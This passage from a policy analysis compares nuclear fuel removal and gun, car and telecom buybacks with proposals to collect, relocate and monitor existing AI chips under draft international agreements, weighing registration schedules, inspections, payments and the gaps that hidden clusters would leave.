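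The Australian buyback certainly missed some guns. During a national amnesty in 2017, twenty years after the buyback, people handed in more than 57,000 guns, a few thousand of them semi-automatic or pump-action models. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission has estimated that at least 260,000 illegal guns remain, including many that owners should have surrendered or registered after 1996.

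Owners probably gave up their guns in the buyback more because they were compelled to than because of the price. An owner who kept a banned gun could no longer sell it legally or take it to a shooting range, and risked prosecution. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put chip owners in a similar position. A cluster is harder to hide than a gun because it draws power and is useless when switched off, but it can earn far more for the person hiding it.

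Australians also kept buying types of guns that remained legal. By about 2016, according to University of Sydney researchers, imports had brought the number of private guns back to its level before Port Arthur, although the population had grown by about a third. That took about 20 years, compared with about five weeks for chip makers to replace a tenth of the world's AI chips.

#### The dispute over deaths

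Gun deaths fell after 1996, but they had already been falling before, and researchers still disagree about how much the reforms contributed.

Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill found the largest effect, in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (2010). They compared states, because people in some handed in many more guns per head than people in others. If the buyback saved lives, deaths should have fallen most where it removed the most guns. Gun suicides followed this pattern, and Leigh and Neill estimate that the buyback cut the gun suicide rate by almost 80%. They found no significant change in other suicides, which suggests that people did not switch methods. The estimate for gun homicides was similar in size but much less certain, because Australia had few gun homicides. The comparison also covers only eight states and territories, so one unusual state can change the result considerably.

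Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran reached a more skeptical conclusion in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* (2007). They projected pre-1996 trends forward and checked whether later deaths fell below the projection. Gun suicides did, but gun homicides did not. Suicides by other methods eventually fell too, so something other than the law may have been responsible for the drop in gun suicides. David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, objected in *How to Find Nothing* (2009) that this kind of test could easily miss a real effect. When a rate is already low and is projected to fall further, there is little room for the law to show a difference.

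Baker and McPhedran belonged to shooting organizations, while Simon Chapman, one of the best-known researchers on the other side, had campaigned for stricter gun laws. Despite his campaigning, Chapman was cautious in a 2016 study with Philip Alpers and Michael Jones. They reported that gun deaths had fallen faster after the reforms than before, but that suicides and homicides without guns had also fallen faster. They couldn't say whether the gun laws had caused the change.

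Mass shootings are harder still to interpret. Chapman and his colleagues counted 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur. The next on that scale was in 2018. The gap is long enough to suggest that the reforms helped, but such events are rare. Nobody can isolate the effect of the payments, because the ban, the licensing rules and the buyback were introduced together.

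The program also did not cover the guns criminals used most. Peter Reuter and Jenny Mouzos called it "a massive buyback of low-risk guns" in the title of their 2003 study. It covered rifles and shotguns, while a separate, smaller buyback in 2003 covered handguns, which are easier to carry and hide. A chip program could make a similar mistake by reporting how many chips it had bought when most came from scattered, half-idle machines.

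### How the programs compare

The table sets the uranium removals and the three buybacks beside a chip program.

| | HEU removal | Telecom equipment | Old cars | Australian guns | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | Few, mostly known | 126 applications in the main group | Hundreds of thousands took part | Hundreds of thousands, never fully counted | Five companies hold 71%; many others unknown |
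| Value over time | Uranium keeps its value; spent fuel can be a burden | Falls | Falls | Falls slowly | Uncertain; rents rose in 2026 |
| Usefulness | None at closed reactors, high at a few others | High | Everyday transport | Sport, hunting and farm work | High, with many uses |
| Type of owner | Mainly states and public institutes | Private carriers, plus some schools | Mainly households | Mainly individuals | Companies, some close to governments |
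| Replacement | LEU fuel at many reactors | Similar equipment from other makers | New car required | Permitted guns | Newer and faster chips |
| Continuing supply | Very little | Ban on new equipment from the same makers | Millions of new cars a year | Banned types restricted; others still on sale | Stock grew 2.6-fold in a year |

The telecom program is the closest match for the companies that own most AI chips, because it involved firms that had to keep their services running. It shows how long removal can take even when the owners cooperate and the government pays nearly all the cost. Australia's buyback is a better guide to small holders, and to what payment can achieve when owners are legally required to sell. The car program is useful mainly for its destruction rule and as a warning about buying back goods near the end of their lives.

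None of these buybacks shows how to get goods out of another country. The Huawei equipment was foreign-made, but it stood on American towers and belonged to carriers that the FCC could regulate. Australian police could prosecute Australians who kept their guns, and customs officers could stop new guns at the border. American officials could neither prosecute people who kept chips in another country nor stop new chips at its border, so the long talks with Belarus, though discouraging, are still the better precedent.

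These buybacks also fail as a model when the danger depends on how many items one person can gather. One gun can kill, and each old car adds a little pollution regardless of how many others are on the road, so removing half of the cars removes very roughly half of the pollution. Telecom equipment is partly an exception, since one compromised device at the center of a network can expose far more traffic than one on a remote tower. But even there, a carrier does not create the danger by collecting a thousand devices.

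With chips, removing half may achieve very little. Suppose a buyback took 500 H100s from every cluster of 1,000. Each cluster could still reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, in 23 days instead of 12. To make it take a year, the government would have to remove about 968 of the 1,000 chips. If it emptied half of the clusters instead, each of the others could still reach the limit in 12 days.

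Uranium is the better comparison here because a bomb maker also needs a minimum amount. A chip program could judge its success by the largest unmonitored cluster that could still exist, much as the National Academies ask whether a single bomb's worth of HEU is vulnerable. But physics limits the amount of uranium in a bomb to a fairly narrow range, and nobody knows the equivalent number of chips.

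## Which nuclear practices could a chip program keep?

A chip buyback could copy parts of uranium removal, even if the overall model may be a poor fit. Removal teams deal with the greatest risk first, use the supplier's records and leverage, and offer a replacement. They pay for transport and security, watch the material from packing to receipt, and then declare the country cleared. Most of this can be adapted to chips, though paying owners seems to matter mainly for small clusters.

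### Dealing with the greatest risk first

Officials can rank uranium sites by how much HEU each holds, how enriched it is and how well guards protect it. The ranking stays useful for years because the uranium hardly changes. Owners' needs have also affected the order, as with the high-performance reactors.

The obvious way to rank chips is by cluster size, since a larger cluster reaches a training limit sooner. Scher and colleagues base their collection schedule on this ranking and rate how useful each method of finding and collecting chips would be at each size. The table gives their schedule with the ratings for payment and sales records.

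| H100-equivalents in cluster | Deadline for registration | Payment, for domestic collection | Payment, for international verification | Sales records, for domestic collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Unrated | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Unrated | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
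| 16 | Year 2 | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

The ratings are the authors' own judgment, with no reported trial or data to support them. In the rating key, "somewhat useful" also means that a government can't rely on the method.

Still, the pattern is plausible. Payment rates highest for clusters of 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, where sales records are less dependable and satellites don't help. Above 10,000 H100-equivalents, operators can usually keep running with monitoring added, so there is less to pay for. The international rating is lower for small clusters, presumably because a list of chips turned in by private owners tells a foreign government little about hidden state projects.

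The schedule starts before the agreement takes effect, with governments tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and preparing secure sites with tamper-proof cameras and bandwidth limiters. On day 1, officials would go to the largest data centers to stop anyone from smuggling chips out, and all owners above the 16-chip threshold would have to report. By day 10, authorities would have used sales records and interviews with data center workers to find the clusters above 1,000. By day 100, they would be monitoring everything above 100, and owners of clusters below 1,000 would be moving their chips to secure sites. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take until year 2.

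Working in stages gives the last owners time to hide their chips. The online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, raise this problem in discussing a similar draft treaty. The delay could matter because a cluster of just under 100 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, so an owner who stayed hidden until year 2 could finish about six training runs at that limit.

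Even so, a chip program should keep this practice. Officials would apply it by monitoring the large data centers in place, and would save most of the payments for later.

### Using the supplier's records and leverage

The few states that exported HEU knew where it had gone, and many of their customers still needed something from them, such as new fuel or a place to send spent fuel.

A chip program would start with sales records. Scher and colleagues want several years of them from chip designers, including startups such as Cerebras and Groq, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. National authorities would see all the records, and foreign inspectors would check samples. Scher and colleagues argue that reviewing the records could expose even a classified government project, since it probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

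Chip records get worse when the chips change owners. CNAS (2025) suggested that the US Commerce Department require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. That would make future records more like nuclear ones, but it wouldn't recover the history of chips that dealers have already resold.

Software updates give suppliers some leverage over chips they have already sold. From day 1 of the MIRI schedule, any chip that received a performance or security update would also have to accept location tracking. Scher and colleagues concede that owners could skip the updates and a capable state could probably defeat the tracking. They expect the tracking to help mostly against individuals and other private owners.

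The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says location software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, not what it is computing. This should reassure owners, but it means an inspector couldn't tell whether somebody had joined ten small clusters into one.

Suppliers have little influence over a small firm that is content with the servers it has. Google, the largest holder of AI computing power, designs many of its own chips, so it is largely its own supplier.

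A chip program should keep the records and use leverage where it exists, but it would need inspectors and police for small clusters.

### Offering a replacement

LEU fuel let many operators give up HEU and keep their reactors. The equivalent for chips would be a processor that serves AI models normally but can't be used in a forbidden training run. Owners would trade their old chips for new ones with built-in controls. Scher and colleagues mention one version, a hardware lock that needs approval from several countries for the chip to keep working.

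One advantage of such a swap over monitored hosting is that the owner could keep the new chips in their own building. But the controls would have to withstand an owner with physical access to the chips and plenty of time to attack them.

The best-known estimate of how long this would take to develop is from 2024, when Aarne and colleagues put it at two to five years for ideal controls and only months for less secure ones that might still be workable, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These figures assume a competent state opponent that would try to break the controls in secret but would suffer badly if caught. More than a year later, the book's online notes reported no significant progress that the writers knew of, and still treated ideal controls as two to five years away.

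Some simpler pieces have appeared since then. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can report where chips are, but it doesn't limit training. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was still urging companies to build verification devices and "inference-only retrofit kits", according to Rodriguez and Cox. Inference means running a finished model, so such a kit would be the closest thing to LEU fuel. His appeal suggests that owners couldn't yet buy one.

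Engineers may be able to avoid replacing the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which network taps record the data passing between machines. The operator commits to these records in advance, so it can't quietly change them afterwards. Inspectors then check random samples on computers with no outside connection. The design is meant to distinguish training from inference and to detect models that aren't on an approved list. It needs equipment around the chips but can use old chips.

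Limited chip supply is another reason to prefer add-on equipment. Replacing 200,000 H100s would take about 80,000 controlled chips as powerful as Nvidia's B300. The new chips would use a fifth less electricity, which owners would like. But manufacturing capacity is the main limit on the growth of AI computing, according to CNAS (2026), so those 80,000 chips would have to come from other customers' orders.

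*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites an estimate that it would take four years to produce new chips that governments could monitor securely. According to its notes, retrofitting old chips might take one or two years if governments are already tracking them.

Replacement may become practical later, but a government starting now couldn't promise it. Monitored hosting is the more realistic substitute until somebody has tested the controls.

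### Paying for transport and security

For a small institute with spent fuel, a removal team's offer to supply the cask and the ship can be worth more than cash.

Chips are much easier to move than nuclear material. A hundred H100s fit in 13 servers, which an ordinary freight company could carry under guard. The owner's main loss is the rent the chips would have earned while out of use. At $2.70 per chip per hour, a two-week move would mean about $91,000 in lost rent for 100 chips. A government could pay this, along with insurance and installation at the new site.

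Space and electricity at the new site are harder to provide. Every 100,000 H100s moved there need about 140 MW, and the notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warn that governments may have to build more data center capacity before they can gather the chips. If officials order owners to move their chips before the site has room and power for them, the chips will sit in storage and compensation will cost more.

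After the move, owners could use their chips over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Many could tolerate the change, but it would be much harder for a hospital or defense contractor that must keep its data on its own premises.

A chip program could keep this practice with few changes. The payment is small compared with the price of the chips, and it removes a reasonable objection from owners who are otherwise willing to comply.

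### Watching the transfer from packing to receipt

In Venezuela, the IAEA kept the fuel under safeguards throughout its removal. Inspectors can measure nuclear material as well as read its label, so someone who substituted ordinary uranium would have trouble hiding it.

A chip transfer could work in much the same way:

1. At the owner's site, inspectors read each serial number and compare it with the register.
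2. They run a short calculation on each chip. A slower chip with a false label would take too long, and a broken one would fail.
3. They seal the servers and travel with them.
4. At the new site they check the seals, read the serial numbers again and repeat the calculation.

Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that declared chips don't leave. They would need only permission to enter, because the work requires no new technology.

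Scher and colleagues propose that international inspectors accompany all major transfers. Small clusters might require too many trips for them to join every one. If 200,000 chips sat in clusters of 100, moving them within 100 days would take 20 transfers a day. National inspectors could handle most of these, with foreign inspectors joining some at random and at short notice.

Inspectors would also need to add up losses across the whole program. One missing server with eight H100s is below the 16-chip line and might look like a clerical error, but 125 such losses could give somebody a cluster of 1,000 chips.

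Of the six practices, this one probably carries over best. Some telecom carriers lost track of Huawei equipment after taking it down, which shows why a chip program would need this practice.

### Declaring a whole country cleared

Announcing that a country has no HEU left gives its leaders something to celebrate and lets removal teams move on. This practice works if officials know about every stock and no new material is arriving. Even under those conditions, officials declared Latin America free of HEU in 2016 while British fuel was still in Caracas.

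A country with a modern economy couldn't stay free of AI chips for long, and an announcement that every chip was accounted for would be out of date at the next delivery. The number of chips in the world is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI figures published in the New York Times in July 2026 and quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). At that rate, there would be about 200 million by the end of 2028.

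The figures behind the announcement could also be wrong. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its estimate for unnamed owners. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, roughly 5% of the world total. The error was in a public estimate rather than an official register, but a government would have to rule out unnamed owners before declaring a country cleared.

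One provision in the MIRI draft does resemble a nuclear clean-out. A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time, under supervision, it would send all its covered clusters and chip-making equipment to coalition-approved sites or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues write that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties, but they acknowledge that it would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons program despite sanctions.

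For ordinary members, officials could make a narrower, dated statement, such as "inspectors have checked every declared cluster above 100 H100-equivalents since June". They would have to keep renewing it, and it would not cover undeclared clusters.

### How Plan A treats existing chips

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a different proposal for dealing with existing chips. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The fullest short account is *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing but is not a listed co-author.

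Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to control the supply of new chips and find the existing ones. They expect to find most of these easily, in giant data centers, and to trace the rest through customer records. The chips then go to licensed data centers called "whitesites", and each country can send auditors to inspect the other's sites. Alexander writes that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

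The planners estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Nobody has tried such a program, so this forecast deserves less weight than its precision suggests. If there were 200 million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 3 million. China now has about 2 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of those would be 30,000. A cluster of that size could reach the MIRI draft's limit in about nine hours.

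Plan A can accept this because it lets companies keep training better models in monitored data centers, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would ban even fairly small training runs, possibly for decades. Plan A's planners calculate that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to build AI that gave it a decisive advantage. By then, the public projects should be far ahead.

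One of the planners gave rougher odds in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading developers had before the deal. The planner estimated about a 10% chance that such a project would reach top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then. On those estimates, preserving the agreement matters more than finding the last few chips.

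If the deal collapsed, both countries would still have the chips they had kept. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem. Plan A addresses it partly through "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means each side could destroy the other's chips. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option, in which each country's officials install kill switches in the other's clusters.

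Alexander's account of the move to whitesites doesn't mention paying the owners, though the full plan may. The MIRI draft does list several kinds of payment.

The AI Futures Project has since recommended a smaller step, verified disclosures of how companies allocate their computing power. Its November 2026 post calls this "a promising first step toward pacing the frontier". Kokotajlo has suggested a related rule that would require developers to use, say, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research. Either measure could begin without moving any chips.

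### A limited program for small clusters

The MIRI ratings suggest that payment could play a modest role in one country, for clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose the country has 2,000 such clusters averaging 100 H100s each, or 200,000 chips. These numbers are invented because nobody has counted clusters of this size. Suppose also that a new law requires owners to take part, since a voluntary offer would attract mostly idle chips.

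Owners have 60 days to declare the location, serial numbers and network connections of their chips, and to name any lender or lessor with a claim on them. Only chips that were in the country before the government announced the program qualify for payment. Officials compare the declarations with sales records and investigate buyers who haven't filed one.

A chip program could keep on-site inspections. A team of two would visit each site to count and test the chips. If each visit takes two days including travel, 40 teams can cover all 2,000 sites in 100 days.

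A chip program could keep the choice between sale and monitored hosting. Owners could sell each chip for $34,000, or keep title and receive $7,000 for moving it to a monitored site. These are the earlier estimates for an H100 if rental prices fall 15% a year. If owners sold 30% of the chips and moved the rest, the government would pay about $3 billion ($2 billion for the sales and $1 billion for the hosting), compared with $6.8 billion to buy them all. It would pay less for broken chips, and inspectors would watch the shredding.

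Inspectors seal the servers before transfer and check them again on arrival. The new sites need about 280 MW of power and strict separation between owners' networks. Without that separation, the program would combine scattered clusters into one that could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 83 minutes.

A chip program could keep audits, with cameras watching the racks and inspectors returning without warning to check the chips and a sample of the work they have done. Inspectors can visit a random sample of clusters instead of all of them. If 5% of clusters break the rules and an inspection always detects it, checking 60 clusters gives a 95% chance of catching at least one violator. If only 1% break the rules, inspectors need to check about 300 for the same chance.

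Audits like these cover only the clusters that owners have declared. If the declarations missed another 2,000 chips and somebody put them together in a cluster, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Informants and police would be more likely than the auditors to find those chips.

Even if every owner in the program complied, it would leave out several other sources of computing power:

- Clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents contain most of the world's AI computing power, and they would need on-site monitoring from the start.
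- Groups of 16 or fewer would stay legal and unregistered. An owner could split 1,000 chips into 63 such groups and reconnect them later. The treaty draft discussed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would only require governments to make a "reasonable effort" to notice new clusters forming from loose chips.
- Sellers could rent computing power instead, and new chips would keep arriving after the cutoff date.
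- Home computers and phones are outside the program too. For now this is a small gap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government would have to enlist 5–10% of all the computers in the world for a secret project of this kind, which it could hardly do secretly. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, Plan A would consider a cap on it, or a redesign that makes the chips useless for training AI.
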